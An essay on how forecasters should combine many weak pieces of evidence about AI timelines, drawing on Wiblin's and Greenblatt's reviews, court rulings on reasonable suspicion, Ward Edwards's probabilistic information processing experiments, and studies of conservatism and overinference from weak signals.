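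Field trials of agents look more independent, because their results have differed greatly from benchmark scores. On GDPval, graders preferred the human's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time, though the graders were AI systems. AA-Briefcase, a newer test, covers a month of messy office work with thousands of files and competing demands. Fable 5 met every requirement in only about 3% of the tasks. In AI Village, a project that gives groups of models real goals such as organising an event, the agents raised $2,000 for charity and got 23 people to come to a park in San Francisco.

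Even so, Fable 5 came first on AA-Briefcase, as it usually did elsewhere. Models may therefore rank much the same on messy work as on tidy benchmarks, even though they perform far worse on it. The level of performance matters more for a timeline than the ranking does, but the studies of the general factor measure only whether models rank similarly across tests. They can't show that an AI that excels at benchmarks is close to doing a whole job.

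Disappointments can share a cause too. The AI-run café in Stockholm lost most of its money, and an AI-run shop in San Francisco went from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent. Andon Labs set up both businesses, so a flaw in how it designs its AI managers would hurt both. Counting them as two independent failures is the same mistake as counting ten benchmark records as ten independent successes.

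### Recounting Wiblin's tally

Wiblin's review of July 2026 is unusually helpful because it lists the evidence in both directions and says how he interpreted each item. Five items made him expect AGI sooner:

- Useful agents arrived about a year earlier than he might have guessed.
- AI revenue grew faster than he expected.
- Anthropic reported that AI was significantly speeding up its work.
- Mythos Preview brought a jump in capability about three months early.
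- Letting models think for longer turned out to cost less than he had believed.

The continuing weakness of AI at messy real-world work made him expect AGI later. The growth in METR's task lengths matched his expectations. He found OpenAI's result in mathematics ambiguous because OpenAI hadn't said how much computing power its model had used or how many other problems it had attempted, so he couldn't tell how often it had failed. Overall, he shortened his timeline by about a year.

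Wiblin gave no likelihood ratios. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five favourable items has a ratio of 1.3 and the unfavourable one has a ratio of 1/1.3. If all six are independent, the unfavourable item cancels one favourable item, and the other four multiply the odds of short timelines by about 2.9, raising a probability of 20% to 42%.

But agents, revenue and the research speed-ups largely reflect one change, coding agents starting to work. If the three count as one item, the total falls to about 1.7 and the probability to 30%.

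| Ratio for each item | Probability if all items are independent | Probability if agents, revenue and speed-ups are one item |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 27% | 23% |
| 1.2 | 34% | 26% |
| 1.3 | 42% | 30% |
| 1.5 | 56% | 36% |
| 2 | 80% | 50% |

Neither column is exactly right. Agents that programmers liked might still have earned little, so revenue adds some evidence. If the three items have a correlation of 0.5, they count as 1.5 independent items. With a ratio of 1.3, the probability is then about 33%.

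There are two reasons to lower the estimate. First, the finding about the cost of thinking for longer corrected a mistake. Wiblin argued in January that AI was on course to become too expensive to use, and later evidence led him to take much of that back. Anyone who never accepted that argument should leave the finding out, which reduces the total with grouping to 1.3 and the probability to about 25%. Second, equal weights may be too generous. Wiblin calls the gap between tidy and messy work possibly the biggest uncertainty about AI. If AI's weakness at messy work halves the odds, the probability is 32% with all items independent and 21% or 22% with the three grouped.

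Wiblin stresses that an update depends on what a person had been predicting. A forecaster who had been more sceptical than he was might reasonably choose higher ratios. Someone who had thought useful agents were ten years away should give their arrival a ratio much larger than 1.3, while someone who had predicted them for the end of 2025 should give it a ratio near 1.

His one-year shift allows a rough check on these totals. If a whole timeline moves a year earlier, the probability of arrival by any date rises by the probability he had previously given to the year after that date. A rise from 20% to 42% would mean he had given 22 percentage points to that one year, which seems like a lot for someone who still sees a real chance that the transition will last until the mid-2030s. A rise from 20% to 30% requires 10 points, which is easier to believe. He published no full probability distribution,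 so the check is not conclusive, but it suggests that his total was closer to the grouped figure.

With the three items grouped, Wiblin's tally contains four separate pieces of evidence that moved him, one of them towards longer timelines. They cover about half a year. At that rate, collecting thirty independent developments would take nearly four years, even counting those that favour long timelines. AI developments may be close to independent in a short list like this one, after grouping, but they are far from independent in a list of headlines.

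### Developments since July 2026

The evidence since Wiblin's review is still mixed. Epoch AI's July newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (2026), describes MirrorCode, a test in which AI works alone for weeks to rebuild real programs from scratch, some of them tens of thousands of lines long. The best model scored 56%. This is further evidence that coding agents work, so it largely belongs with the items Wiblin had already counted. Epoch also reported that models struggled to learn from experience on another new test, EBR-bench, which supports the view that current models lack an important ability.

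OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, with a launch page that includes many benchmark results and claims about speed. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, Astra scored 72.6% in about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% in about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The higher score, the shorter time and the dozen other benchmark results all describe one model, so they should count as one development. For a forecaster who expected OpenAI's next major model to continue the trend, the release has a likelihood ratio not far from 1.

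Whether the scores are treated as independent makes a large difference. Suppose someone's probability was 30% after July, and they gave each of ten Astra scores a likelihood ratio of 1.1. Multiplying all ten ratios would raise the probability to 53%, while treating the ten scores as worth 1.9 independent scores would raise it to about 34%.

Also in September, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace due to AI. This is weak evidence against short timelines, because few people could have been sure of a doubling so soon. If the chance of a sustained doubling by then was 30% under the short-timeline hypothesis and 10% under the long-timeline hypothesis, its absence has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.9, or 0.78. That would roughly cancel one of the favourable items in the illustration.

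A forecaster can't leave the research speed-ups that Wiblin counted in July at their old value and treat the September finding as an unrelated event. One natural reading of the rise in Anthropic's code output was that its research would soon go much faster. Someone who read it that way should have raised their estimate of the chance of a doubling, and should therefore give more weight to its absence. If the report about code had raised that chance to 40% under the short-timeline hypothesis and left it at 10% under the other, the absence of a doubling would have a likelihood ratio of 0.67. Multiplying this by the original 1.3 gives 0.87, so the two reports together would slightly favour long timelines. These probabilities are guesses, meant only to illustrate how the two reports interact.

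The later evidence about spending overlaps with the evidence about revenue. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes an estimate, published in November, that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026 and that its spending was growing fourfold each year. Anthropic can spend this much partly because its customers pay so much, so the estimate mostly confirms the revenue evidence. It also adds some information about future progress, since more computing power makes larger training runs possible.

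Epoch also tested six models on tasks from its own work, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that led its capabilities index. None met Epoch's standard for an employee. This agrees with the café and AA-Briefcase results, so someone who had already accepted that AI was weak at messy work should have expected it and update only a little. But Epoch is a different organisation from Andon Labs, and its work is research and report writing, so a badly designed café manager can't explain the result. If either of the leading models had met the standard, that would have been much stronger evidence for short timelines than one more record on the index.

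## Judging developments one at a time or together

A forecaster who agreed with every likelihood ratio in Wiblin's grouped tally, but set each item aside as too weak to matter, would stay at 20% instead of moving to 30%. This is misaggregation, which means judging each piece of evidence correctly but combining them wrongly.

### Rounding and thresholds

Suppose a forecaster gives short timelines a 5% probability and rounds to the nearest whole percentage. A development with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 raises the probability to just under 5.5%, so the forecaster reports 5% again. If they then forget the fraction and start again from 5%, the next such development has no effect either. After thirty such developments they still report 5%, while exact arithmetic gives about 48%.

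Someone who starts at 6% and rounds in the same way does not get stuck. The first development takes them to 6.6%, which they round up to 7%, and after thirty developments they report 53%, the correct figure. Rounding to whole percentages only stops forecasts from moving if they are 5% or less, or 95% or more. Rounding to the nearest five points is much worse, because a ratio of 1.1 never moves a probability by more than 2.4 points, so a forecast that starts at a multiple of five always rounds back to it. Forecasters can avoid this problem by keeping the exact odds and rounding only the published figure.

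A forecaster who ignores all news below a certain strength makes a similar mistake, which can make the forecast too low or too high. In case B, a hit has a ratio of 1.1 and a miss has a ratio of 0.1, so twenty-nine hits and one miss should raise a probability of 20% to 28%. A forecaster who ignores everything weaker than a factor of 2 counts only the miss and falls to 2.4%.

Forecasters can also err in the other direction, updating too far toward short timelines, when breakthroughs are rare and dramatic. Suppose a breakthrough has a 10% chance in any month if timelines are short and a 5% chance if they are long. A month with a breakthrough then has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favor of short timelines, and a quiet month has a ratio of 0.95. If two breakthroughs happen in thirty months, the 28 quiet months slightly outweigh them, so a 20% forecast of short timelines should fall to 18%. A forecaster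 who ignores the quiet months would raise it to 50%.

A threshold on the running total does much less harm. A forecaster could record every ratio but publish a revision only when the accumulated factor passes 1.5. If each hit has a ratio of 1.1, the forecaster would publish one revision for every five hits without losing any evidence.

### Expected results and separate excuses

Forecasters can also dismiss each result by deciding afterwards that they expected it. This can be misleading even when it is true every time. In case B, someone with a long timeline expected each hit but didn't expect thirty in a row. Hindsight makes the problem worse because people can easily remember a 70% expectation as a 90% one, which raises the apparent chance of thirty hits in a row from about 1 in 44,000 to 4%.

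Another way to dismiss a development is to find an excuse for it. Perhaps the answers to one benchmark leaked into the training data, one revenue figure came from a single large customer, and one company showed only its best demonstration. Suppose a forecaster has unrelated excuses for twenty developments, and each excuse is 70% likely to be right. The probability that all twenty are right is $0.7^{20}$, or about 0.08%. A forecaster who accepts every excuse because it is more likely than not is treating 70% as certainty, and will be wrong about six of them on average.

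An excuse for discounting a development should reduce its likelihood ratio, not exclude it altogether. Suppose a development has a ratio of 1 if its excuse is right and 4/3 if the excuse is wrong. If the excuse has a 70% chance of being right, the average ratio is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 4/3, which is 1.1. Twenty such developments, each with an equally good excuse, multiply the odds by 6.7 and raise a probability of 20% to 63%.

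A single excuse that covers all twenty developments is different, because it can be 70% likely as a whole. It can also remove nearly all of the evidence, as in the earlier example of companies that train their models for benchmarks. But a forecaster who uses a shared excuse is claiming that the developments are dependent. If companies are training for benchmarks, the forecaster should expect the next record to fall too. If the excuse turns out to be false, all twenty developments count again at once. With a likelihood ratio of 1.1 each, they would move the forecaster from 20% to 63%.

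### When ignoring small news is harmless

Most AI news is best ignored on the day it comes out. The first reports of a new model are often wrong or incomplete, and a forecaster choosing between a likelihood ratio of 1.05 and 1.1 for a headline is mostly guessing. Waiting a few months saves effort and gives outside evaluators time to test the model. It doesn't change the final answer, because the product of the ratios is the same whenever and in whatever order they are multiplied. A forecaster can therefore ignore thirty small developments during the year, as long as they weigh all thirty in December.

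This defence only works if the December review happens and the forecaster still has the evidence. The psychologist Ward Edwards (1966) noted in *Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems* that someone who updates at once needs very few records. They can discard a piece of independent evidence once it has changed the odds, while someone who postpones the update has to keep it. By December, a forecaster without notes will probably remember the dramatic releases and forget the quiet months, which brings back the problem with thresholds.

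Postponing an update also leaves the forecast out of date in the meantime. Wiblin's tally contained about two separate items per quarter. If both favoured short timelines, each with a likelihood ratio between 1.1 and 1.3, a forecast of 20% would be three to ten points too low by the end of the quarter. An error of that size is acceptable for most people, unless they are about to make a large decision that depends on the forecast.

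### The totality of the circumstances in court

American courts have argued about the same question in cases where police stop someone because of several weak clues. In 1998 a border patrol agent in Arizona, Clinton Stoddard, stopped a minivan that had come through during the agents' shift change, on a dirt road that smugglers used to avoid a checkpoint. The driver, Ralph Arvizu, slowed sharply and didn't look at him, the children in the back had their knees unusually high, and all the children waved at him in an odd, mechanical way for several minutes. Stoddard found more than 100 pounds of marijuana, some of it under the children's feet.

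An appeals court held that a traffic stop lacked the "reasonable suspicion" the law requires. It went through ten factors in turn and gave seven of them little or no weight. It reasoned, for example, that drivers often slow down when they see the police and that children often do odd things. It decided that the other three factors were not enough. In *United States v. Arvizu* (2002), the US Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. It held that judges must consider "the totality of the circumstances" and rejected a "divide-and-conquer analysis" in which a clue counts for nothing if it has an innocent explanation.

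The arithmetic supports the Supreme Court. If the seven factors were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of only 1.1, together they would nearly double the odds that Arvizu was smuggling. They were probably not fully independent, because a driver who is nervous around the police for any reason might both slow down and avoid looking at an agent. Those two clues together may provide little more evidence than either one alone.

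In *District of Columbia v. R.W.* (2026), the Supreme Court applied the same rule to a police stop in Washington at about two in the morning. An officer answered a call about a suspicious car, and two people ran from it as soon as he arrived. The driver then began to back out with a rear door still open. The local appeals court set aside the call and the running passengers, and found that the hour and the car's movement were not enough to justify the stop. The Supreme Court reversed, repeating an earlier statement that "the whole is often greater than the sum of its parts". The combined likelihood ratio of these clues is larger than the product of their separate ratios. Backing out with a door open might be carelessness, but it looks much more suspicious when two passengers have just fled from the police.

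Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson argued in dissent that any readable opinion has to go through the factors one by one, find that some have no weight, and then add up the rest. I think her method is right, and forecasters need it too, since they have to estimate each ratio before they can multiply them. The mistake is to round a small weight down to zero before adding. Jackson allowed that the passengers' flight may have deserved some weight.

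The comparison with forecasting has limits. A court only needs to decide whether the combined evidence meets the low standard of reasonable suspicion, while a forecaster needs to estimate how strong that evidence is. Courts also see an unusual sample of stops, because a driver whose car contains nothing illegal has no evidence to ask a judge to exclude, so fruitless stops rarely reach court. The appeals court in Arvizu's case also reasonably worried that weighing many facts case by case makes decisions unpredictable. An overall judgment about AI timelines is similarly hard for others to check.

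### Letting a computer multiply

In the 1960s Edwards proposed that people should judge each piece of evidence and leave the combining to a computer. He designed "probabilistic information processing systems" for military uses, such as deciding whether an attack was coming. An expert would estimate how much more likely each report was under one hypothesis than under another, and the computer would multiply the ratios.

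He and his colleagues tested this on 34 students, who first learned the history of an imaginary world set in 1975. Each student worked through 18 scenarios, each with 60 reports from radar, spies and satellites, and judged how likely each of five possible wars was compared with continued peace. The odds always started at 5 to 1 in favour of peace. One group estimated likelihood ratios, which the computer multiplied. The other groups combined the evidence themselves, by revising the odds, revising a probability, or naming a fair price for insurance against the war. The table uses lines that Edwards fitted to the results to show the other groups' final odds of war to peace when the computer's total reached a given value.

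| Computer multiplies ratios | People revise odds | People revise probabilities | People price insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99:1 | 4.0:1 | 4.6:1 | 1.9:1 |
| 19:1 | 2.0:1 | 2.4:1 | 1.2:1 |
| 1:1 | 1:1.7 | 1:1.3 | 1:1.9 |
| 1:19 | 1:6.0 | 1:4.0 | 1:4.2 |
| 1:99 | 1:11.9 | 1:7.7 | 1:6.6 |

The groups mostly agreed about which war the evidence favoured, but they disagreed greatly about how strongly. When the computer's total had multiplied the odds of war by about 500, people who revised the odds themselves had multiplied them by only 20. Edwards had hoped for an improvement of 10% or 20%, but by his measure the computer extracted more than twice as much from the evidence as the next best method.

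However, more extreme odds are not necessarily more accurate. Edwards's team had invented the reports, and nobody could calculate the correct odds, so the main experiment can't show whether the computer was right or overconfident. In a smaller experiment where the correct odds were known, the multiplied ratios were far better than people's own running odds. They were roughly comparable with the correct odds, though sometimes too extreme and sometimes not extreme enough. Other tests had mixed results. In one, people inferred from bomb impacts which of three targets an enemy was aiming at. Multiplying their estimates gave better results than asking them for the final probabilities, but slightly worse results in a more complicated version of the task.

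The system also can't use evidence that people don't enter. In the main experiment, about 90% of the ratios that students estimated were between 0.91 and 1.1, and Edwards notes that most were exactly 1. He had taught the students to expect this because most reports really were meaningless. Compared with the other groups, they recorded slightly fewer ratios between 1.1 and 1.4 and many more above 2, so their larger totals came mainly from the stronger reports. If a forecaster enters 1 for each of thirty developments that deserve 1.1, the computer will return 1. To notice a ratio that small, a forecaster probably has to write down two probabilities, such as 55% and 50%, and divide.

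Seeing the running total can distort the estimates too. In a follow-up with eleven of the students, six could see the current odds change as they entered their ratios. Their final odds moved only about two thirds as far, on a logarithmic scale, as those of the five who couldn't. Edwards concluded that the six were partly choosing ratios to produce the total they wanted. The groups were small and one student was very erratic, but a forecaster can easily guard against this by writing down the ratio for a new model before looking up their current timeline.

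The most serious problem with judging AI developments one at a time is that they can depend on one another. Edwards deliberately chose reports that had little to do with one another, and called this the least realistic feature of his experiment. He thought having a computer multiply the separate judgments would still have an advantage when the reports were connected, though perhaps a smaller one. But a computer given judgments of ten benchmark scores from one model would multiply all ten as if they were independent.

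Composite hypotheses are easier to handle. *Probabilistic information processing systems* (Edwards, Phillips and colleagues, 1968) describes a version in which people estimate a ratio for each pair of hypotheses, or for enough pairs to work out the rest. A forecaster with one short-timeline hypothesis and two long-timeline scenarios would need two ratios for each development. In the earlier example with hard last obstacles, a computer given both ratios would correctly stop at 33% after thirty hits.

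### Judging the whole record

A forecaster can ask how probable the whole year's record was under each hypothesis, instead of multiplying the ratios for each development. This doesn't require assuming that the developments are independent. Suppose that before the year begins, the forecaster defines what would count as a slow, normal or fast year, and gives a fast year a 40% chance if timelines are short and a 20% chance if they are long. A fast year then has a likelihood ratio of 2, however many headlines it contains, and raises the probability of short timelines from, for example, 20% to 33%.

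The categories need to be broad. Edwards and his colleagues first tried to estimate the probability of each report directly, but couldn't. One report said that the cake at a diplomatic reception had candied flowers on it. Changing "flowers" to "edelweiss" made the report less probable, whether or not a war was coming. Similarly, the exact events of any year in AI are extremely improbable under every hypothesis. The irrelevant details cancel in the ratio, but they make the two separate probabilities almost impossible to estimate.

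This method also depends on an overall judgment, and Edwards's students seem to have been too cautious in making such judgments, a tendency that researchers have studied in detail in the laboratory. It therefore works best as a check on the itemised list. If a forecaster's list multiplies to 17 but the year as a whole seems only twice as likely under short timelines, one of the two numbers is wrong. Averaging them would hide the error. The list may contain repeats or leave out misses, or the overall judgment may be too cautious.

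Grouping developments by their shared causes, as with Wiblin's tally, is a compromise between the two methods, but the result depends largely on the number of groups. At a likelihood ratio of 1.1 per group, ten groups raise a probability of 20% to 39%, while five raise it only to 29%. People can therefore get the timeline they prefer by counting everything once as "AI keeps improving" to keep it long, or by finding reasons to split groups to make it shorter. Choosing the groups before estimating the ratios makes it harder to adjust the result in this way.

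Reviews at fixed dates help keep forecasters from postponing updates indefinitely. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) tentatively planned one every quarter. They also stop forecasters from reviewing their timelines only after an exciting launch, when they are likely to focus on the latest model and neglect other evidence. But a quarter may contain so little independent evidence that a forecaster dismisses it as too small to matter, repeating the rounding mistake on a larger scale. It helps to compare each new forecast with the one from a year or two earlier as well as with the previous one.

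### Greenblatt's review of 2025

Ryan Greenblatt, for example, noticed this problem and corrected for it when he revised his timelines after GPT-5. At the start of 2025 he saw several reasons to expect fast progress. Companies had used little computing power for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, so they could quickly use more. OpenAI might not yet have tried hard to train models for long software projects. And some very large training runs seemed to have failed for accidental, fixable reasons.

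By July he had a list of disappointments, which he set out in *Should we update against seeing relatively fast AI progress in 2025*. Two new Claude models were somewhat worse than fast progress would have implied. No company had released a much better model as a result of larger or improved initial training. OpenAI had released nothing much better at software engineering than o3, which it had announced seven months earlier. He had also come to think that o3's training had concentrated on software more than he had realised, and that the gains weren't very large. Elon Musk's company xAI appeared to have greatly increased its training for little gain.

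Several of these developments could plausibly be explained away. Anthropic might simply be worse than OpenAI at reinforcement learning. OpenAI had announced o3 seven months earlier but had released it only three months earlier. And xAI might have done a bad job. If each explanation independently had a 70% chance of being right, the chance that all three were right was about a third. Greenblatt still counted the evidence, though he gave the xAI result only a little weight because he thought incompetence was a likely explanation. Even so, he worried that he had updated too little overall and was "still operating on cached beliefs".

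He planned to reconsider two to six weeks after GPT-5's release and wrote down what he expected. His median guess was that GPT-5 would succeed half the time on METR's software tasks that take a person 2 hours and 45 minutes. More than six hours would have been a large jump and a sign of fast progress. The result was close to his guess, at 2 hours and 17 minutes, or 2 hours and 41 minutes after one commenter excluded failures unrelated to the model's ability.

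The release itself was therefore weak evidence, yet he then cut his probability for the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. When a reader objected that he was making too much of one model, he replied at Redwood Research (2025) that the update was "not mostly from GPT-5", which had only prompted him to write up his conclusions about the year. He gave no likelihood ratios, but they needn't have been far from 1. If the five disappointments and GPT-5 were independent, a ratio of 0.9 for each of the six would account for nearly the whole revision. They overlapped, since most of them concerned whether companies could get quick gains from more training, so the individual ratios would have to be somewhat lower.

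In his review for Redwood Research, Greenblatt worked out what full automation by 2029 would now require, instead of adjusting his old figure step by step. AI would probably have to complete month-long tasks 80% of the time by the start of 2028. He gave that about a 25% chance, because the length of tasks models can complete would have to double every 96 days, and he expected it to double every 170. Automating research engineering would then probably take more than another year, and automating the rest of AI research another 3 to 18 months. A forecast rebuilt this way can't stay at its old figure because small changes were rounded away, since the old figure isn't used in the calculation. But a mistake about any step can make the whole forecast wrong.

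Judging developments one at a time can make a timeline too short or too long. Greenblatt's correction was towards a longer one, and if he had accepted each excuse in turn, his timeline would have stayed too short by his own reading of the evidence. In some ways a slowdown is easier to miss than a breakthrough. He pointed out that a model far above the trend would be obvious, whereas the difference between two and three hours on METR's tasks is hard to measure. Someone who reacts only to obvious news would therefore notice jumps but miss a gradual shortfall.

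One commenter largely agreed with Greenblatt but saw some reason for caution. In 2020, people might have expected companies to turn language models into popular chatbots right away. By the middle of 2022 this hadn't happened, and some smart people wondered whether the technology had stalled, but the chatbots arrived within a year. The same kind of delay could explain every disappointment on Greenblatt's list.

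That suggestion gained some support in early 2026, when Greenblatt raised his probability for the end of 2028 to just under 30%. In about a year, his probability for almost the same date had fallen by nearly half and then more than doubled. His second review, also for Redwood Research, included evidence against the change, such as AI's poor judgment, which he thought was improving much more slowly than its other abilities. He also warned that his estimates were unstable and could change with further thought. The reversal doesn't prove that the 2025 revision was a mistake, because good evidence can favour long timelines one year and short ones the next. Two revisions by one person are also far too few to show whether forecasters tend to move too little.

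## Experiments on how people combine weak signals

In most laboratory experiments, people who see several pieces of evidence revise their beliefs by less than the total warrants. But when they see a single, very weak piece, they tend to revise too much. A forecaster could make both mistakes at once, and the errors would partly cancel.

### Bags of poker chips

In 1968, Ward Edwards, who wanted computers to multiply people's likelihood ratios for them, described the classic task. Two bags each hold 1,000 poker chips, one with 700 red and 300 blue, the other with 300 red and 700 blue. The experimenter tosses a coin to choose a bag, then draws twelve chips from it, putting each one back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. The participant has to estimate the probability that this is the mostly red bag.

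Each red chip has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, in favour of the mostly red bag, and each blue chip counts equally strongly against it. The four blue chips cancel four of the red ones. The remaining four red chips multiply the odds by 2.33⁴, or about 30, so the probability that the bag is the mostly red one is about 97%. Edwards reported that people typically say between 70% and 80%.

Those answers cover between a quarter and two fifths of the correct distance in log-odds. Edwards called this conservatism, and his rule of thumb was that people need two to five observations to change their opinion as much as one should. The students who weighed reports from his imaginary world were at the milder end of that range when compared with the computer's totals.

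Edwards considered three explanations: people might misjudge how strong the evidence from each chip is, they might judge each chip correctly but combine the evidence badly, or they might dislike stating extreme numbers. He mainly blamed the way people combine the evidence.

In 1966 Lawrence Phillips and Edwards varied how informative each chip was, and found that people were less conservative when the chips were less informative. This limits how far the bag experiments apply to AI news. A chip with a likelihood ratio of 2.33 provides about as much evidence as nine developments with a ratio of 1.1, so we can learn little from the standard bags about how people treat evidence that weak.

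The economist Daniel Benjamin (2018), in *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*, reviewed the experiments that followed. He concluded that people overwhelmingly infer too little from signals, even from small samples. He discusses three theories of why, which roughly match Edwards's explanations:

- People have wrong beliefs about samples. For example, they may think that the share of red chips varies as much in a large sample as in a small one, which makes a large sample seem less informative than it is.
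- People understand the samples but give the evidence too little weight when they revise their beliefs.
- People avoid beliefs close to 0% or 100%.

If the error comes from how people combine signals, a forecaster should be able to fix it by multiplying the likelihood ratios on paper. If it comes from avoiding extreme beliefs, it should hardly affect a forecast that is still far from 0% or 100%.

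An experiment in *Disentangling Suboptimal Updating* (Agranov and Reshidi, 2024) supports Edwards's diagnosis. When participants started at 50% and received one signal, the vast majority gave exactly the right probability, however close it was to 0% or 100%. They made mistakes when they had to combine two signals. These mistakes grew as the signals became more accurate and as the gap between the two accuracies widened.

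Suppose one test with 85% accuracy indicates that a project will fail and another with 80% accuracy indicates that it will succeed. The chance of success is then 41%. If the accuracies are 97% and 92%, the gap is still five points, but the chance of success is only 26%. People don't adjust their answers enough between the two cases. When the signals were less accurate and their accuracies were closer together, Agranov and Reshidi found that the average answers were statistically indistinguishable from the correct ones. So people may be able to combine two weak signals fairly well, but this doesn't show that they could do the same with thirty.

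Conservatism can also be described as missed evidence. Participants in an experiment by Aydogan, Baillon and colleagues (2025) behaved as if they had missed 28% of the signals. They also misread 19% of the signals that contradicted what they already believed. A forecaster who starts at 20% on short timelines and sees thirty developments, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.1, should end up at about 81%. If the forecaster misses 28% of the developments and counts 19% of the rest as evidence for long timelines, the result is about 47%.

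### Two positive tests for a rare trait

People make a much larger error when they learn what each piece of evidence would imply by itself. Piccione and Rubinstein pose this problem in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals* (2026). One newborn in a hundred has a certain genetic trait. Of the babies who test positive on test A, 70% have the trait, and of those who test positive on test B, 20% do. The tests are conditionally independent. How likely is it that a baby who tests positive on both has the trait?

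The answer is 98.3%. The odds start at 1 to 99. Test A alone raises them to 70 to 30, so its likelihood ratio is 231. Test B alone raises them to 20 to 80, a ratio of about 25. Multiplying the starting odds by both ratios gives about 58 to 1.

Piccione and Rubinstein put versions of this question to students at New York University and the University of East Anglia. They said the trait affected "a very small proportion" of newborns instead of 1%, and accepted any answer consistent with a proportion of up to 5%. They therefore counted answers of at least 91% as correct for the 70% and 20% tests, and at least 98% for a pair of tests at 80% and 60%. A third version replaced the tests with university courses and the trait with going on to graduate school.

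| Answer | Newborns, 70% and 20% | Newborns, 80% and 60% | Students, 70% and 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3% | 1% | 1% |
| Average of the two figures | 20% | 27% | 27% |
| Product of the two figures | 14% | 21% | 7% |
| Larger of the two figures | 14% | 15% | 20% |
| Anything above the larger figure, including correct answers | 20% | 18% | 21% |
| Number of respondents | 93 | 91 | 97 |

About half to two thirds of the respondents in each group averaged the figures, multiplied them or chose the larger one. Averaging is especially odd when both tests are positive, because it implies that the positive result on test B makes the trait less likely than test A alone did. The survey offered no reward for a correct answer, and the students took only about two minutes. But Piccione and Rubinstein report that the answer also surprised many of their colleagues, including some who work with probabilities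 professionally.

They also asked 94 people the same question with a starting probability of 20%. Test B then leaves the probability unchanged, so it provides no evidence, and the correct answer is the 70% from test A. Only 17% of respondents gave that answer, and some of them may have reached it by choosing the larger figure. About a sixth went above 70%. People need the starting probability to combine figures like these, but many seem to ignore it.

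A positive result on Test B, with a likelihood ratio of 25, is very strong evidence. It seems weak only because the trait is so rare that it remains unlikely even after a positive result. An AI development of that strength would raise a 1% probability of transformative AI within two years to 20%, and nobody would dismiss it as minor. The survey is therefore more relevant to people who dismiss strong evidence because the conclusion is still improbable than to people who miss the combined force of weak evidence, such as thirty model releases.

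The averaging rule would still produce large errors if forecasters applied it to weak evidence. Starting from 20%, a single development with a ratio of 1.1 gives 21.6%. A forecaster who works out this figure separately for each of thirty developments, then averages the results or takes the largest, still gets 21.6%. A few respondents used a rule that at least moves the estimate in the right direction. They subtracted each figure from 100%, multiplied the results together, and subtracted the product from 100%. This gives 76% for the two tests, which is too low, but 99.9% for thirty developments, which is far too high. Forecasters can avoid all of these errors by updating their latest probability each time instead of the original one.

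Averaging can also lose evidence when people learn from one another. Piccione and Rubinstein analyse a simple model in which each newcomer to a society gets a private hint about which of two claims is true, then asks one existing member for their opinion and averages it with the hint. If each hint is right two thirds of the time, opinions settle into a permanent spread between 33% and 67%, and a third of the population leans towards the false claim, the same share as if nobody talked. If everyone used Bayes' rule instead, a society in which everybody knew the truth could remain that way.

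Piccione and Rubinstein don't claim that the model is realistic. Averaging also works well when people have seen the same evidence and differ only in their errors of judgment, which probably describes AI forecasters better. But if one forecaster has followed revenue and another research automation, and each has moved from 20% to 40% for separate reasons, their average forecast is 40%, while the combined evidence supports 64%.

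### How people read a single weak signal

For a long time, experimenters hardly studied signals as weak as most AI news. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) noticed in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* that standard single-signal experiments had always used signals that were at least 60% accurate, which means a likelihood ratio of at least 1.5. They tested a much wider range of signal strengths.

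The 500 participants were told that a computer had picked one of two decks of cards at random. One deck had more diamonds and the other had more spades. Each participant saw the suit of one card and estimated the probability that the computer had picked each deck. The decks held 337 or 1,665 cards, so the proportions were awkward to work out. The likelihood ratio of a card ranged from about 1.02 to 20.

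Almost everyone moved in the right direction, but they didn't distinguish enough between weak and strong cards. They treated the weakest cards as more than twice as strong as they were, on the log-likelihood scale, and the strongest as about two thirds as strong. If $S$ is the true log-likelihood ratio, the average perceived strength was close to

$$\hat{S} = 0.88 \times S^{0.76}$$

This curve implies the following readings.

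| True likelihood ratio | Average perceived ratio |
|---|---|
| 1.02 | 1.05 |
| 1.1 | 1.16 |
| 1.3 | 1.37 |
| 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 7.6 |

People overreacted to signals that were less than 64% accurate, which is a likelihood ratio of about 1.8, and underreacted to more accurate ones. In a follow-up with another 500 people, the switch came at 68%, or a ratio of about 2.1. A typical AI development is much weaker evidence than a signal at either threshold, so these results predict that a forecaster who stops to consider one will overreact to it.

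Augenblick and colleagues' explanation is that people know which way a piece of news should move their beliefs but have only a rough idea of how strong it is. They therefore adjust their guess towards the strength of a typical signal, which makes weak news seem stronger than it is and strong news seem weaker. The exponent in the formula would be 1 if people could judge strength perfectly, and it falls as their guesses get worse.

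This also explains why Agranov and Reshidi found that people handle a single signal almost perfectly. Someone who starts at 50% and knows that a signal is 80% accurate can just answer 80%. Forecasters aren't told how accurate a benchmark record is as a signal, so the awkward decks are the better comparison for them.

Small errors in judging weak evidence can add up to a large error in an AI timeline forecast. Thirty developments, each with a true likelihood ratio of 1.02, multiply the odds by only 1.8 and raise a probability of 20% to 31%. If a forecaster reads each ratio as 1.1, they multiply the odds by 17 and raise the probability to 81%. People's average error in the card experiment was smaller, with the curve turning 1.02 into 1.05, but even that error would multiply the odds by 3.8 and raise the probability to 49%. The argument that weak developments add up to a large update could therefore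 be persuasive mostly because people can't tell 1.02 from 1.1.

Cards are an artificial test, so Augenblick and colleagues also asked 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chance of winning after each of several made or missed shots. A first-quarter basket is weak evidence about who will win, and one late in the game is much stronger. The fans gave first-quarter shots about 1.6 times the weight they deserved and fourth-quarter shots less than two thirds of the weight they deserved.

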